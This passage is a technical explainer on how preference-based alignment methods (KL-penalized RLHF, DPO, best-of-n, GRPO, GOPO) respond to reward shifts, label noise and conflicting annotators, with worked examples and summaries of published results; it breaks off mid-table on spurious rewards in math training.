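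Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the weights before rescaling are 0.5e² ≈ 3.69, 0.3e ≈ 0.82 and 0.2, which add up to 4.71. The optimal policy therefore gives response A 78% of the time, B 17% and C 4%.

Adding 100 to every reward multiplies all three weights by e¹⁰⁰. Z(x) grows by the same factor, so the policy doesn't change. Doubling every reward changes the probabilities to 92%, 7% and 1%. Halving β would have the same effect, so if a reward model's scores are all too large by the same factor, a developer can correct for this by raising β. But no single β can correct a reward model whose scores are twice too large on medical questions and about right on poetry.

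Adding a constant for each prompt is also the only change that leaves the policy the same. If rewards r and r′ give the same π*, subtracting one reward formula from the other leaves

$$r'(x,y) - r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{Z'(x)}{Z(x)}$$

and the right side doesn't depend on the response. Two rewards therefore have the same KL-optimal policy exactly when their difference depends on the prompt alone. (Such a shift is potential shaping, with the prompt as the starting state.)

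This holds only for responses that the reference policy can produce. If a response has zero reference probability, the optimal policy never produces it, whatever its reward. Language models give almost every string some probability, though often a tiny one. A disagreement about the reward of a very unlikely response usually makes no practical difference, but the smaller β is, the smaller the disagreement needed to matter. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a billion and all other responses have equal rewards. With β = 1, its reward must be about 21 points higher than theirs for the optimal policy to produce it half the time. With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, about 2 points is enough.

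In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) study an objective that has no reference policy and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied responses. The optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where α is the weight of the bonus, so reward shifts that depend only on the prompt still cancel. But two training methods can ignore the same reward differences and still perform differently. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize posts, no version trained with the bonus beat the starting model, while KL-penalized training stayed stable at a learning rate at least ten times higher.

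### How direct preference optimization uses the shift

Bradley–Terry labels comparing responses to the same prompt can determine that prompt's rewards only up to an added constant. This constant doesn't affect the KL-optimal policy, so unlimited labels of this kind determine the policy completely if the comparisons link all the responses to each prompt.

Direct preference optimization relies on this match. Rafailov and colleagues substitute the formula for the reward into the Bradley–Terry model. The two β log Z(x) terms cancel, which leaves this loss:

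$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^+ \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^- \mid x_i)} \right)$$

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward. In the example, the optimal policy's implicit rewards for A, B and C are 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55, each 1.55 less than the original rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

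Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for any reward, exactly one prompt-only shift produces a reward of this form, provided that every response has positive reference probability. The substitution therefore doesn't rule out any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can express.

### Optimizers that discard reward magnitudes

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each response when no two scores are equal:

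$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = P\big(r(x,y') \le r(x,y)\big)^n - P\big(r(x,y') < r(x,y)\big)^n$$

where y′ is a random response from the reference policy. The formula depends on which responses score higher than which, but not by how much. With n = 2, the probability of A in the example is 1² − 0.5² = 75%.

Another common optimizer is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO samples a group of G responses to each prompt and converts each reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes the policy toward or away from that response:

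$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Subtracting the mean cancels any shift, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any rescaling. Both happen separately for each prompt.

The table compares the policies that these methods produce in the three-response example. The last column uses a fourth set of rewards, which keeps the order but makes B almost as good as A. Each cell lists the probabilities of A, B and C in percent.

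| Optimizer | Rewards 2, 1, 0 | 102, 101, 100 | 4, 2, 0 | 2, 1.9, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-penalized optimum, β = 1 | 78, 17, 4 | 78, 17, 4 | 92, 7, 1 | 63, 34, 3 |
| GRPO with very large groups, β = 1 | 84, 12, 4 | 84, 12, 4 | 84, 12, 4 | 68, 29, 3 |
| Best-of-2 | 75, 21, 4 | 75, 21, 4 | 75, 21, 4 | 75, 21, 4 |

With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, best-of-2 comes close to the KL-penalized optimum, but the two methods respond differently when the rewards change. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to imitate best-of-n. Their lower bound on the training objective resembles the usual KL-penalized objective, but it replaces a response's reward with the logarithm of the response's percentile among reference responses. Any increasing transformation of the rewards leaves the percentiles unchanged.

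Best-of-n can still depend on how the reward model ranks inferior responses. Mira and Tom both put A first but ranked B, C and D in opposite orders. If each of the four responses has a reference probability of one quarter, best-of-4 fails to draw A 32% of the time, and it can then select different responses depending on whose labels are used. With n = 16, it fails to draw A 1% of the time.

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives the formula used for the GRPO figures, which applies to policies that further GRPO updates would leave unchanged. GRPO normalizes the rewards but not the KL penalty, so the penalty's effective weight is βσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards under the current policy. Doubling the rewards doubles σ and therefore the effective penalty, so the policy stays the same. At these policies, GRPO's penalty also behaves like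 the usual KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, which is why the first two rows differ even for the original rewards.

In a group of two, the higher-scoring response always has an advantage of 1 and the other an advantage of −1, so GRPO uses only their order. This makes near-ties much more important. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers that the reference policy gives equally often, and a reward model scores one of them 0.001 higher. With β = 0.04, the default in a popular training library, the KL-penalized optimum gives the better-scoring answer 50.6% of the time. Under Vojnovic and Yun's formulas, GRPO gives it 98% of the time with groups of two and more than 99.9% with very large groups. If another set of labels led to a reward model with the opposite tiny preference, the KL-penalized policies would barely differ, while the GRPO policies would give nearly opposite answers.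 (Real training usually stops well before this point, and GRPO also limits the size of each update, which the formulas ignore.)

Normalizing rewards separately for each prompt also discards information about which prompts matter most. If one prompt's responses range from dangerous to good medical advice and another's differ only in punctuation, both groups get advantages of the same overall size. A reward model trained on Whitfill and Slocum's payment labels would reflect this difference, but GRPO would remove it before updating the policy. Vojnovic and Yun show that the objective becomes similar to that of standard RLHF if GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation and uses the ordinary KL penalty.

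Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, go further than GRPO and discard magnitudes deliberately. They argue that a reward model trained on comparisons predicts which response is better more reliably than how much better it is. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, gives the best response in each group an advantage of 2, gives the worst −2, and spaces the rest evenly by rank:

$$A_i = 2 - (\text{rank}_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

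If a group contains A, B and C once each, GOPO's advantages are 2, 0 and −2 for all four sets of rewards in the table. GRPO's are 1.22, 0 and −1.22 for the first three sets, but 0.76, 0.65 and −1.41 for the last, because B's reward there is nearly as high as A's.

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with both methods, using eight responses per prompt. For the largest model, at the checkpoints they compared, GPT-5 picked GOPO's summaries over GRPO's 52–61% of the time and GOPO's chat responses 46–59% of the time. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

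These results don't establish that discarding magnitudes caused the improvement. With groups of eight, the average squared advantage is 1.7 in GOPO and 1 in GRPO, so GOPO gives reward more weight relative to the KL penalty. Choi and colleagues note that GOPO's policies move away from the reference policy faster, but most of their comparisons match the number of training steps rather than the distance moved. Rescaling GOPO's advantages to the same average size as GRPO's would separate the effect of discarding magnitudes from the effect of larger advantages.

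GOPO could also amplify labelling noise. Near-ties like those from Lee and colleagues' small labeller barely affect a reward model, but GOPO still spreads the advantages of eight responses from 2 to −2 when the reward model's scores for them are almost equal.

### When a reward model only needs the right order

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict how often people prefer one response to another. It only needs to be order-consistent, meaning that it ranks any two responses the same way as the true reward:

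$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score. An order-consistent reward model can stretch or squeeze the gaps between rewards as long as it never changes their order.

The argument is correct for best-of-n, GOPO's advantages and GRPO with groups of two, which depend only on how responses to the same prompt are ranked. That ranking is also enough for an optimizer that finds the top response to every prompt. But if a model must trade off some prompts against others, as in the examples from Whitfill and Slocum and from Zhao and colleagues, the result also depends on how much each prompt matters.

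The argument fails for the KL-penalized optimum and for GRPO with larger groups. In the table, rewards of 2, 1, 0 and rewards of 2, 1.9, 0 have the same order, but B's probability under the KL-penalized optimum is 17% with the first and 34% with the second. Two reward models with these scores would both have 100% pairwise accuracy.

Sun and colleagues tested an alternative to the Bradley–Terry model. They trained an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response would win its comparison, without showing it the other response, and used the classifier's output as the reward. Across more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry reward models, except when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. An existing reward model supplied the labels and also scored the results.

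All of these tests used best-of-500. Sun and colleagues give several reasons for that choice, including the cost of training a new policy for every run. Their results are therefore good evidence about an optimizer that uses only the order of the rewards, but they don't show that the classifiers would work equally well with a KL penalty.

Sun and colleagues also tried comparing responses to different prompts. Such labels can reveal shifts in reward that depend only on the prompt, so two labellers who agree on every same-prompt pair might disagree on cross-prompt pairs without wanting different policies. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs nonetheless selected better responses. Learning the shifts can't be the direct reason, because best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, which all have the same shift. The gain was largest when responses to the same prompt were very similar,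 which suggests that cross-prompt pairs helped by offering clearer contrasts.

### When DPO and RLHF reach the same policy

DPO and RLHF with a separate reward model have the same optimal policy if they use the same labels, reference policy and β, and if both models can fit their targets exactly. This holds even if the labels don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that the two methods still coincide when labellers have different preferences, because both maximize the same likelihood.

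Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs another condition. For every labelled pair, they require the RLHF-optimal policy to give the preferred response a higher probability than the other one:

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)}{\beta}$$

The condition fails when the reference policy strongly favors the worse response. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference policy gives the better one 10% of the time. If its reward is 1 point higher and β = 1, the RLHF-optimal policy gives it only 23% of the time.

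Yang and colleagues' own equations give RLHF and DPO the same optimum, even in the case where their paper concludes that the two methods optimize fundamentally different objectives. With unlimited Bradley–Terry labels, 73% of the labels favor the better response, and the DPO loss is lowest when the policy gives that response 23% of the time, as in RLHF. Their condition determines only whether this shared optimum favors the better response.

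Their warning about DPO's loss is still useful, because a DPO policy can misrank labelled pairs even when training has worked as intended. In this example, the average loss falls from 0.69 at the start of training to its minimum of 0.58, yet the policy gives the worse response 77% of the time. Yang and colleagues propose adding a margin to the loss to push the policy further toward the preferred responses. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, this raised a Llama model's win rate to 32.6%, compared with 28.9% for DPO. Because the margin changes the objective, the gain isn't evidence that DPO failed to reach the RLHF optimum.

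The two methods can reach different policies when the policy model cannot represent the optimal policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) attributes differences between the best policies they can reach to such limits in the policy model or the reward model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) explains that when the policy model is limited in this way, DPO fits the closest reward that the model can express.

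For example, suppose a policy can't distinguish two kinds of prompt and must answer both with the same probabilities. On a quarter of prompts, response A is better by 4 points, and on the rest, B is better by 1. The reference policy is split evenly between A and B, and β = 1. RLHF with an accurate reward model averages the rewards, which puts A ahead by 0.25 points, so the policy answers A 56% of the time. DPO instead matches the average label. Labellers prefer A 98% of the time on the first kind of prompt and 27% on the second, or 45% overall, so the DPO policy answers A 45% of the time. The two methods produce opposite majority responses from the same labellers' preferences because, under the logistic curve, a reward gap four times as large moves the label frequency only about twice as far from 50%.

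Training runs with the same optimum can still produce different policies. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, on generating positive movie reviews. DPO achieved higher reward at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO used the true reward instead of a reward model. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On news articles, the same two policies scored 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

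## How label errors and conflicting annotators average out

A reward model learns from many labels at once, so correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh a mistake on one pair. This works for random mistakes, but not for mistakes that consistently favor the same kind of response. When annotators want different things, pooling their labels resolves the conflict by a voting rule implicit in the training loss.

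### Random flips

Suppose a labeller would prefer A to B with probability p, but a slip reverses each label with probability ε. The recorded label then favors A with probability

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

The probability p′ is 1 − 2ε times as far from one half as p is. If ε is below one half, this factor is positive, so p′ stays on the same side of one half as p. With ε = 0.2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.56.

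Random label errors lower agreement much more than they harm the final choice. Two labellers who know the correct label for every pair but independently reverse it 20% of the time agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, those where both are right or both are wrong. Yet the majority of five such labels is right 94% of the time, and the majority of eleven 99%. A reward model similarly averages out errors across pairs, so with enough data, training on either labeller's labels leads to the same top choice.

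Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If random mistakes caused all their disagreement, each labeller would be wrong on about 16% of pairs, and those errors could easily average out over a large dataset. But we can't tell from the agreement rate whether the labellers made mistakes or had different preferences.

Flips also shrink the estimated reward differences. If the flip rate ε is 0.2, a 90% preference rate becomes 74%, which lowers the reward difference under the Bradley–Terry model from 2.20 to 1.05. With just two responses, the fitted difference can't exceed 1.39 at this flip rate, however much better one of them is.

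Label flips don't affect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the rewards, but they do change a KL-penalized policy. With two responses, an even reference policy and β = 1, the policy gives the better response 90% of the time when trained on clean labels and 74% when trained on flipped labels. Lowering β to about 0.48 restores the 90%. But flips shrink large reward differences more than small ones, so on a prompt where clean labels would favor the better response 99% of the time, the policy with the lower β would give it only 94% of the time.

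In principle, a developer doesn't need to know ε, because a constant flip rate replaces the logistic curve with a flatter one, and Kallus's theorem covers unknown curves.

### Experiments with flipped labels

The labelling errors tested in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* probably hurt performance on Montezuma's Revenge so much because points are rare in that game. Most pairs of clips are ties, so there are few informative labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

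In Q\*bert, the reward model trained on human labels missed fine distinctions within short clips, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but its total reward over 1,000 steps still tracked the true score well.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) ran a similar test on language-model data. They reversed randomly chosen labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels reversed, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. Shen and colleagues conclude that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of labels are wrong.

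That conclusion is too generous, because a coin flip already gets half of all pairs right. If a reward model's peak accuracy is 70%, a coin flip's 50% is already 71% of that peak. A model that keeps 90% of its peak accuracy is right 63% of the time and has lost about a third of its advantage over chance. A model that keeps 79% is right only 55% of the time.

The experiment does support the arithmetic of random flips. As the error rate rose, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5. Shen and colleagues attribute the models' resilience to their becoming less certain instead of reversing their predictions. On one dataset, the noise improved calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) because the original model had been overconfident.

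### Correcting for a known flip rate

If a developer knows ε, it is possible to undo the shrinkage. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the usual DPO loss with

$$\hat L_\varepsilon = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y^+,y^-) - \varepsilon\,L(y^-,y^+)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here L(y⁺, y⁻) is the ordinary loss for the recorded label and L(y⁻, y⁺) is the loss for the opposite label. With ε = 0.2, the new loss is 1.33 times the first minus 0.33 times the second. Its average over the random flips equals the loss on the clean label, because the terms for the wrong label cancel. In the earlier example, the recorded rate is 74%, so the policy fits (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 90%.

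An older method, conservative DPO, adds the second term instead of subtracting it. This shrinks the preference again, from 74% to 64%. The method guards against overconfidence but doesn't recover the clean preference.

The correction cannot restore lost information. For a simple class of policies, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound under which labels flipped at rate ε require about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as clean ones. That is 2.8 times as much at a 20% flip rate and 25 times at 40%.

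In one test, researchers trained GPT-2 Large to write positive movie reviews after reversing 40% of the preference labels. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO, and 0.99 for robust DPO, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. The test suited robust DPO because the flips were random, the flip rate was known, and the researchers had already removed pairs with similar rewards from the dataset.

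Real datasets don't come with a known flip rate, so Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ε on held-out data. For a pair that appears only once, the corrected loss falls without limit as the policy moves toward the recorded label, even if that label is wrong. The error bound avoids this problem by assuming that the policy's parameters are bounded.

### Errors that lean the same way

Now suppose that labellers always choose the longer response, and that the shorter one is better in one pair out of ten. Their labels are correct on 90% of pairs, and they agree with one another on every pair. They score higher on both accuracy and agreement than the labellers who flip 20% of labels at random. But more data won't correct their mistakes, and a policy trained on their labels will learn to favor longer responses.

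The Atari experiments contain real cases of this. In Pong and Breakout, the human labeller prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. The resulting reward model sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeller penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate differ from pair to pair. Their method, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), minimizes

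$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,p_i + \varepsilon_i\,(1-p_i)\big]$$

where $p_i$ is the policy's estimate of the clean probability of the recorded label. A small logistic model predicts the flip rate $\varepsilon_i$ from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is, and how far apart the policy's implicit rewards are. Training alternates between this model and the policy. If $\varepsilon_i$ rises above one half, the method treats the recorded label as evidence for the opposite preference.

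To test it, they reversed labels on pairs with certain combinations of these features and trained a 1-billion-parameter model. The table gives accuracy on clean test pairs and the win rate against the model before preference training.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy with 0%, 10%, 40% flipped | Win rate with 0%, 10%, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| HH_Golden, DPO | 98.9%, 93.5%, 58.6% | 87.0%, 34.1%, 26.9% |
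| HH_Golden, FA-DPO | 99.6%, 99.2%, 98.8% | 88.7%, 88.9%, 78.6% |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 68.2%, 61.8%, 51.9% | 67.0%, 60.1%, 64.4% |
| UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | 73.1%, 67.2%, 70.8% | 66.9%, 68.5%, 69.8% |

Accuracy did not reliably show how reversed labels changed DPO's behavior. On HH_Golden, reversing 10% of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy by only 5 points but its win rate by 53 points. On UltraFeedback, reversing 40% of the labels left its accuracy close to chance but barely lowered its win rate.

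The collapse on HH_Golden doesn't prove that errors linked to features do more damage than random ones, because Xu and colleagues don't report a run with 10% random flips on the same data. With no added flips, FA-DPO's win rates were within two points of DPO's, so the test doesn't show that the method helps much with the errors already in these datasets.

FA-DPO also couldn't correct for labellers who always choose the longer response. Its features, such as the average length and the size of the length difference, describe the pair as a whole and don't show which response is longer. The method can therefore learn that labels are less reliable when lengths differ a lot, but not that they favor the longer response.

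### The voting rule inside the reward model

With annotators who want different things, there may be no single correct label for errors to scatter around. A reward model still has to give each response one score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry fitting then ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting score named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda count is its average rate of being preferred:

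$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

The average is over the responses y′ that the developer uses for comparisons, and P pools all annotators.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each response's score is zero, which means that

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big]$$

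The right side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Random flips therefore preserve the order of many responses, because they turn each count B into ε + (1 − 2ε)B, which doesn't change the ranking by count.

The theorem assumes unlimited labels and a reward model that can score every response independently. Real reward models have to generalize. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that a restricted model can reverse a preference that all annotators share.

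Borda counts can differ from average rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equal-sized groups of users who judge summaries of different lengths. The last column shows how often, on average, each summary is preferred to the other two if users make Bradley–Terry errors.

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average reward | Preferred |
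|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. Two groups mildly prefer it to the long one, and together they slightly outweigh the remaining group's strong preference for the long one. This happens because a preference of 4 to 1 can't change the label frequency much more than a smaller preference would.

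How much this matters depends on the optimizer. One that picks the top response always picks medium. With an even reference policy and β = 1, DPO gives the medium summary 33.6% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy that best serves the average reward. Users' errors again reveal some of the strength of their preferences. If the same users made no errors, two thirds of them would prefer medium in each comparison, and DPO would give it half the time.

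Taking a majority vote before training makes the problem worse. With enough annotators per pair, a 50.3% majority for medium becomes a label that always favors it. The developer has then switched to Copeland's voting rule, which counts how many rivals each response beats by majority.

Shirali and colleagues tested DPO in a small simulation with 40 possible responses arranged in a circle. Each of three equally common user types had a favorite position, at −10, 0 or 10, and valued responses less the further they were from it. Average reward was highest near −10 and 10, but DPO favored responses near 0, as the Borda count predicts. This mismatch depends on the chosen rewards, because if the three types had cared equally strongly, the middle would have had at least as high an average reward as the outer positions.

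Choosing the middle can be reasonable. A response that everyone can accept may be better for a public chatbot than one that delights some users and annoys the rest, and Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count rewards such broad acceptability. Using the average reward is also a choice about whose interests count and by how much. But a developer who wants the average reward won't reliably get it from standard training.

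The Borda count also depends on which responses appear in the comparisons, which is harder to defend. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two groups judge three responses. Raising one response's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two DPO ranks first, even though nobody's preferences change. In their analysis of 1,519 Pew survey questions, a different mix of comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. When all annotators share one reward, every mix of comparisons gives the same ranking.

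### Different populations, identical labels

Two crowds can produce the same pooled labels and still want different policies. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70% of people prefer option 1 by one point and the other 30% strongly prefer option 2. If the 30% prefer option 2 by 10 points, option 1 wins 51.2% of comparisons, although option 2 is better by 2.3 points on average. A crowd in which everyone prefers option 1 by 0.05 points would also choose it 51.2% of the time.

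Training on pooled labels therefore gives both crowds the same policy.

Aouad and colleagues explain why strong preferences have so little influence on the fitted reward. In a simplified setting, that reward is a weighted average of people's rewards, with the most weight on people whose choices are close to coin flips. Their formula implies that a person's influence levels off as their preferences get stronger, because doubling an already strong preference roughly halves its weight and leaves the person's contribution about the same. This is milder than their own conclusion that training ignores people with the strongest preferences.

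*Position*, a 2026 ICML paper, argues more broadly that when subgroups conflict, pooled preference pairs cannot identify both the mix of subgroups and each subgroup's preferences, no matter how large the sample is. In a simulation with two opposed groups, a single reward model predicted the pooled preferences with a mean squared error of 0.008, but its error on each group's preferences was about eight times as large. The paper recommends that developers report the composition of their annotator pool, how well the model fits each subgroup, how much the data leave unidentified, and how far the results depend on the assumed mix.

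Those recommendations are sensible, but the claim is too broad. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that pooled pairs do identify a mixture of exactly two Bradley–Terry groups if there are at least five items, apart from exceptional cases with zero probability. Counting unknowns makes the result plausible. Five items give ten choice frequencies for nine unknowns (four relative rewards for each group, plus the groups' relative size). Four items would give six frequencies for seven unknowns.

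Statisticians call this generic identifiability. Strict identifiability would allow no exceptions, as *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) explains. One exception is a population of two equally large groups with exactly opposite preferences, which produces a 50–50 split on every pair, however strong those preferences are. It would take enormous datasets to tell apart populations close to this case. The theorem also requires exactly two groups, and a developer rarely knows how many there are. The simulation in *Position* shows that one reward model can't represent two opposed groups, which is a different problem from whether the labels contain enough information to find them.

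### Learning more about the annotators

Recording who gave each label removes much of the ambiguity. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each type of user, averaging the models' scores, and relabeling the data with the result. This recovers the average reward if the developer can identify the types and put their rewards on a common scale, but it requires more training and storage.

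A less demanding option is to link two labels from the same person. Suppose we ask each person in the earlier crowds about the same pair twice, and their errors are independent. In the crowd where everyone is nearly indifferent, people repeat their first answer 50% of the time. In the divided crowd, they repeat it 72% of the time. Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to estimate how much reward differences vary between people, then add a correction to the DPO loss. In the simulation with 40 responses, the corrected policy favored the outer positions.

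If every user type labels every pair, training only on the unanimous pairs recovers the average reward. This works because label errors sometimes make types with opposing preferences vote the same way. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that a unanimous vote favors one response equal the sum of the types' reward differences. For the long and medium summaries, the sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 in favor of long. Only 9% of comparisons are unanimous, and long wins 73% of those.

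The method leaves the other 91% of the data unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three user types, any loss of this kind that recovers the right policy must discard every pair with a disagreement. They also tried the method on a language model, with three simulated user types that preferred long, short or medium-length text. Agreement with the average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO policies. But they redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

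Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect conflict without information about annotators. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each response, and a wide range suggests that some hidden factor affects the labels. They tested this on a dataset that mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. Penalizing responses with a wide range of predicted scores made the reward model less likely to prefer harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training.

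The sign estimator also works with anonymous labels, but it requires people's rewards to be spread symmetrically around the average. The majority then always prefers the response with the higher average reward, so Aouad and colleagues fit a reward model that agrees with as many labels as possible, instead of one that matches the label frequencies. In practice, they use a smooth approximation to the number of agreements, because the exact count gives training no gradient to follow.

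In a test on 200 simulated people built from survey interviews, with GPT-4o-mini supplying each one's preferences, standard fitting disagreed with the population's average preferences on about 13% of pairs, and the sign estimator on less than 8%. The sign estimator also did better than a method that used annotator identities to sort people into two, three or five groups. The simulated population didn't have to satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the estimator seems to tolerate some asymmetry.

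Averaging can't handle all disagreement between annotators. In the population with a 70–30 split, option 1 still wins 51.2% of comparisons, so the sign estimator also picks it. Measuring how much the 30% lose from that choice would require more information about them, such as repeated labels or stated preference strength.

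## Policies that barely depend on the labels

Two label sources can also train equally good policies because the labels hardly affect the result. The training data or the starting model may determine most of what a policy does, whatever the reward.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns only from a fixed set of recordings. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) used five algorithms to train about 16,000 policies this way on simulated robot tasks. Besides the true reward, they used three wrong ones: zero for every step, a random number for every step, and the true reward with its sign reversed.

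In one task, a robot has to hop forward without falling. Policies trained on the wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that had produced the recordings and a policy trained to imitate those recordings. They sometimes beat the policy trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright longer, although none of the wrong rewards favors staying upright.

The explanation starts with pessimism. An offline algorithm can't find out what follows an action that the recordings don't contain, so most such algorithms assume that it ends badly. The policy therefore has a reason to avoid unrecorded actions, and also recorded actions that lead to unrecorded situations later. Li and colleagues call this incentive a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

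$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying within the data}$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward in the dataset, right or wrong. The reward only chooses among policies that stay within the data. If all of those policies are good, any reward will produce a good one.

Many datasets come close to this because of how people collect them. A recording of the hopping robot stops when the robot falls, so the long recordings show competent hopping. To stay within the data for long, a policy must also hop competently.

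Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Recordings of good hopping run to the end, while recordings of stumbling stop at a fall after 100 steps. A reversed reward gives −1 for each step of hopping and 0 for each step of stumbling. If the algorithm assumes −10 for every step outside the data, including the 900 steps missing after the fall, stumbling totals −9,000 and hopping totals −1,000, so the policy hops. Copying recorded actions one at a time is less reliable, because an action can be common in the recordings and still lead to a fall.

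For the hopping and walking robots, Li and colleagues removed the final transitions from the recordings before training on the wrong rewards. This probably matters because, in the example, an algorithm that accounted for a fall ending the episode without further penalty would favor falling.

The effect disappears when the data contain many ways to survive. In another task, every recording of a running robot lasts 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs. Wrong rewards there mostly produced policies no better than imitation. When the recordings mixed mediocre running with expert running, performance fell as the reward moved further from the true one. The reward also mattered more for the hopping and walking robots when their recordings were varied. The algorithm matters too. Conservative Q-learning, one of the five, failed almost completely on the walking datasets when the reward was wrong.

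This is a reason to doubt the offline comparison described earlier, in which a hopping robot scored about the same whether the labels came from people or a program. If nearly every policy that stayed within the recorded data hopped well, almost any labels would have produced a similar score. The survival instinct doesn't explain the results of Metcalf and colleagues, because their simulated walkers gathered new experience throughout training.

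### Random rewards in mathematics

Language models can also improve under rewards that contain no information. The experiments showing this use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. These rewards score single answers and are not preference labels.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark before this training. They replaced the correct reward with several others.

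| What earns a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the starting model often gives | 24.1 |
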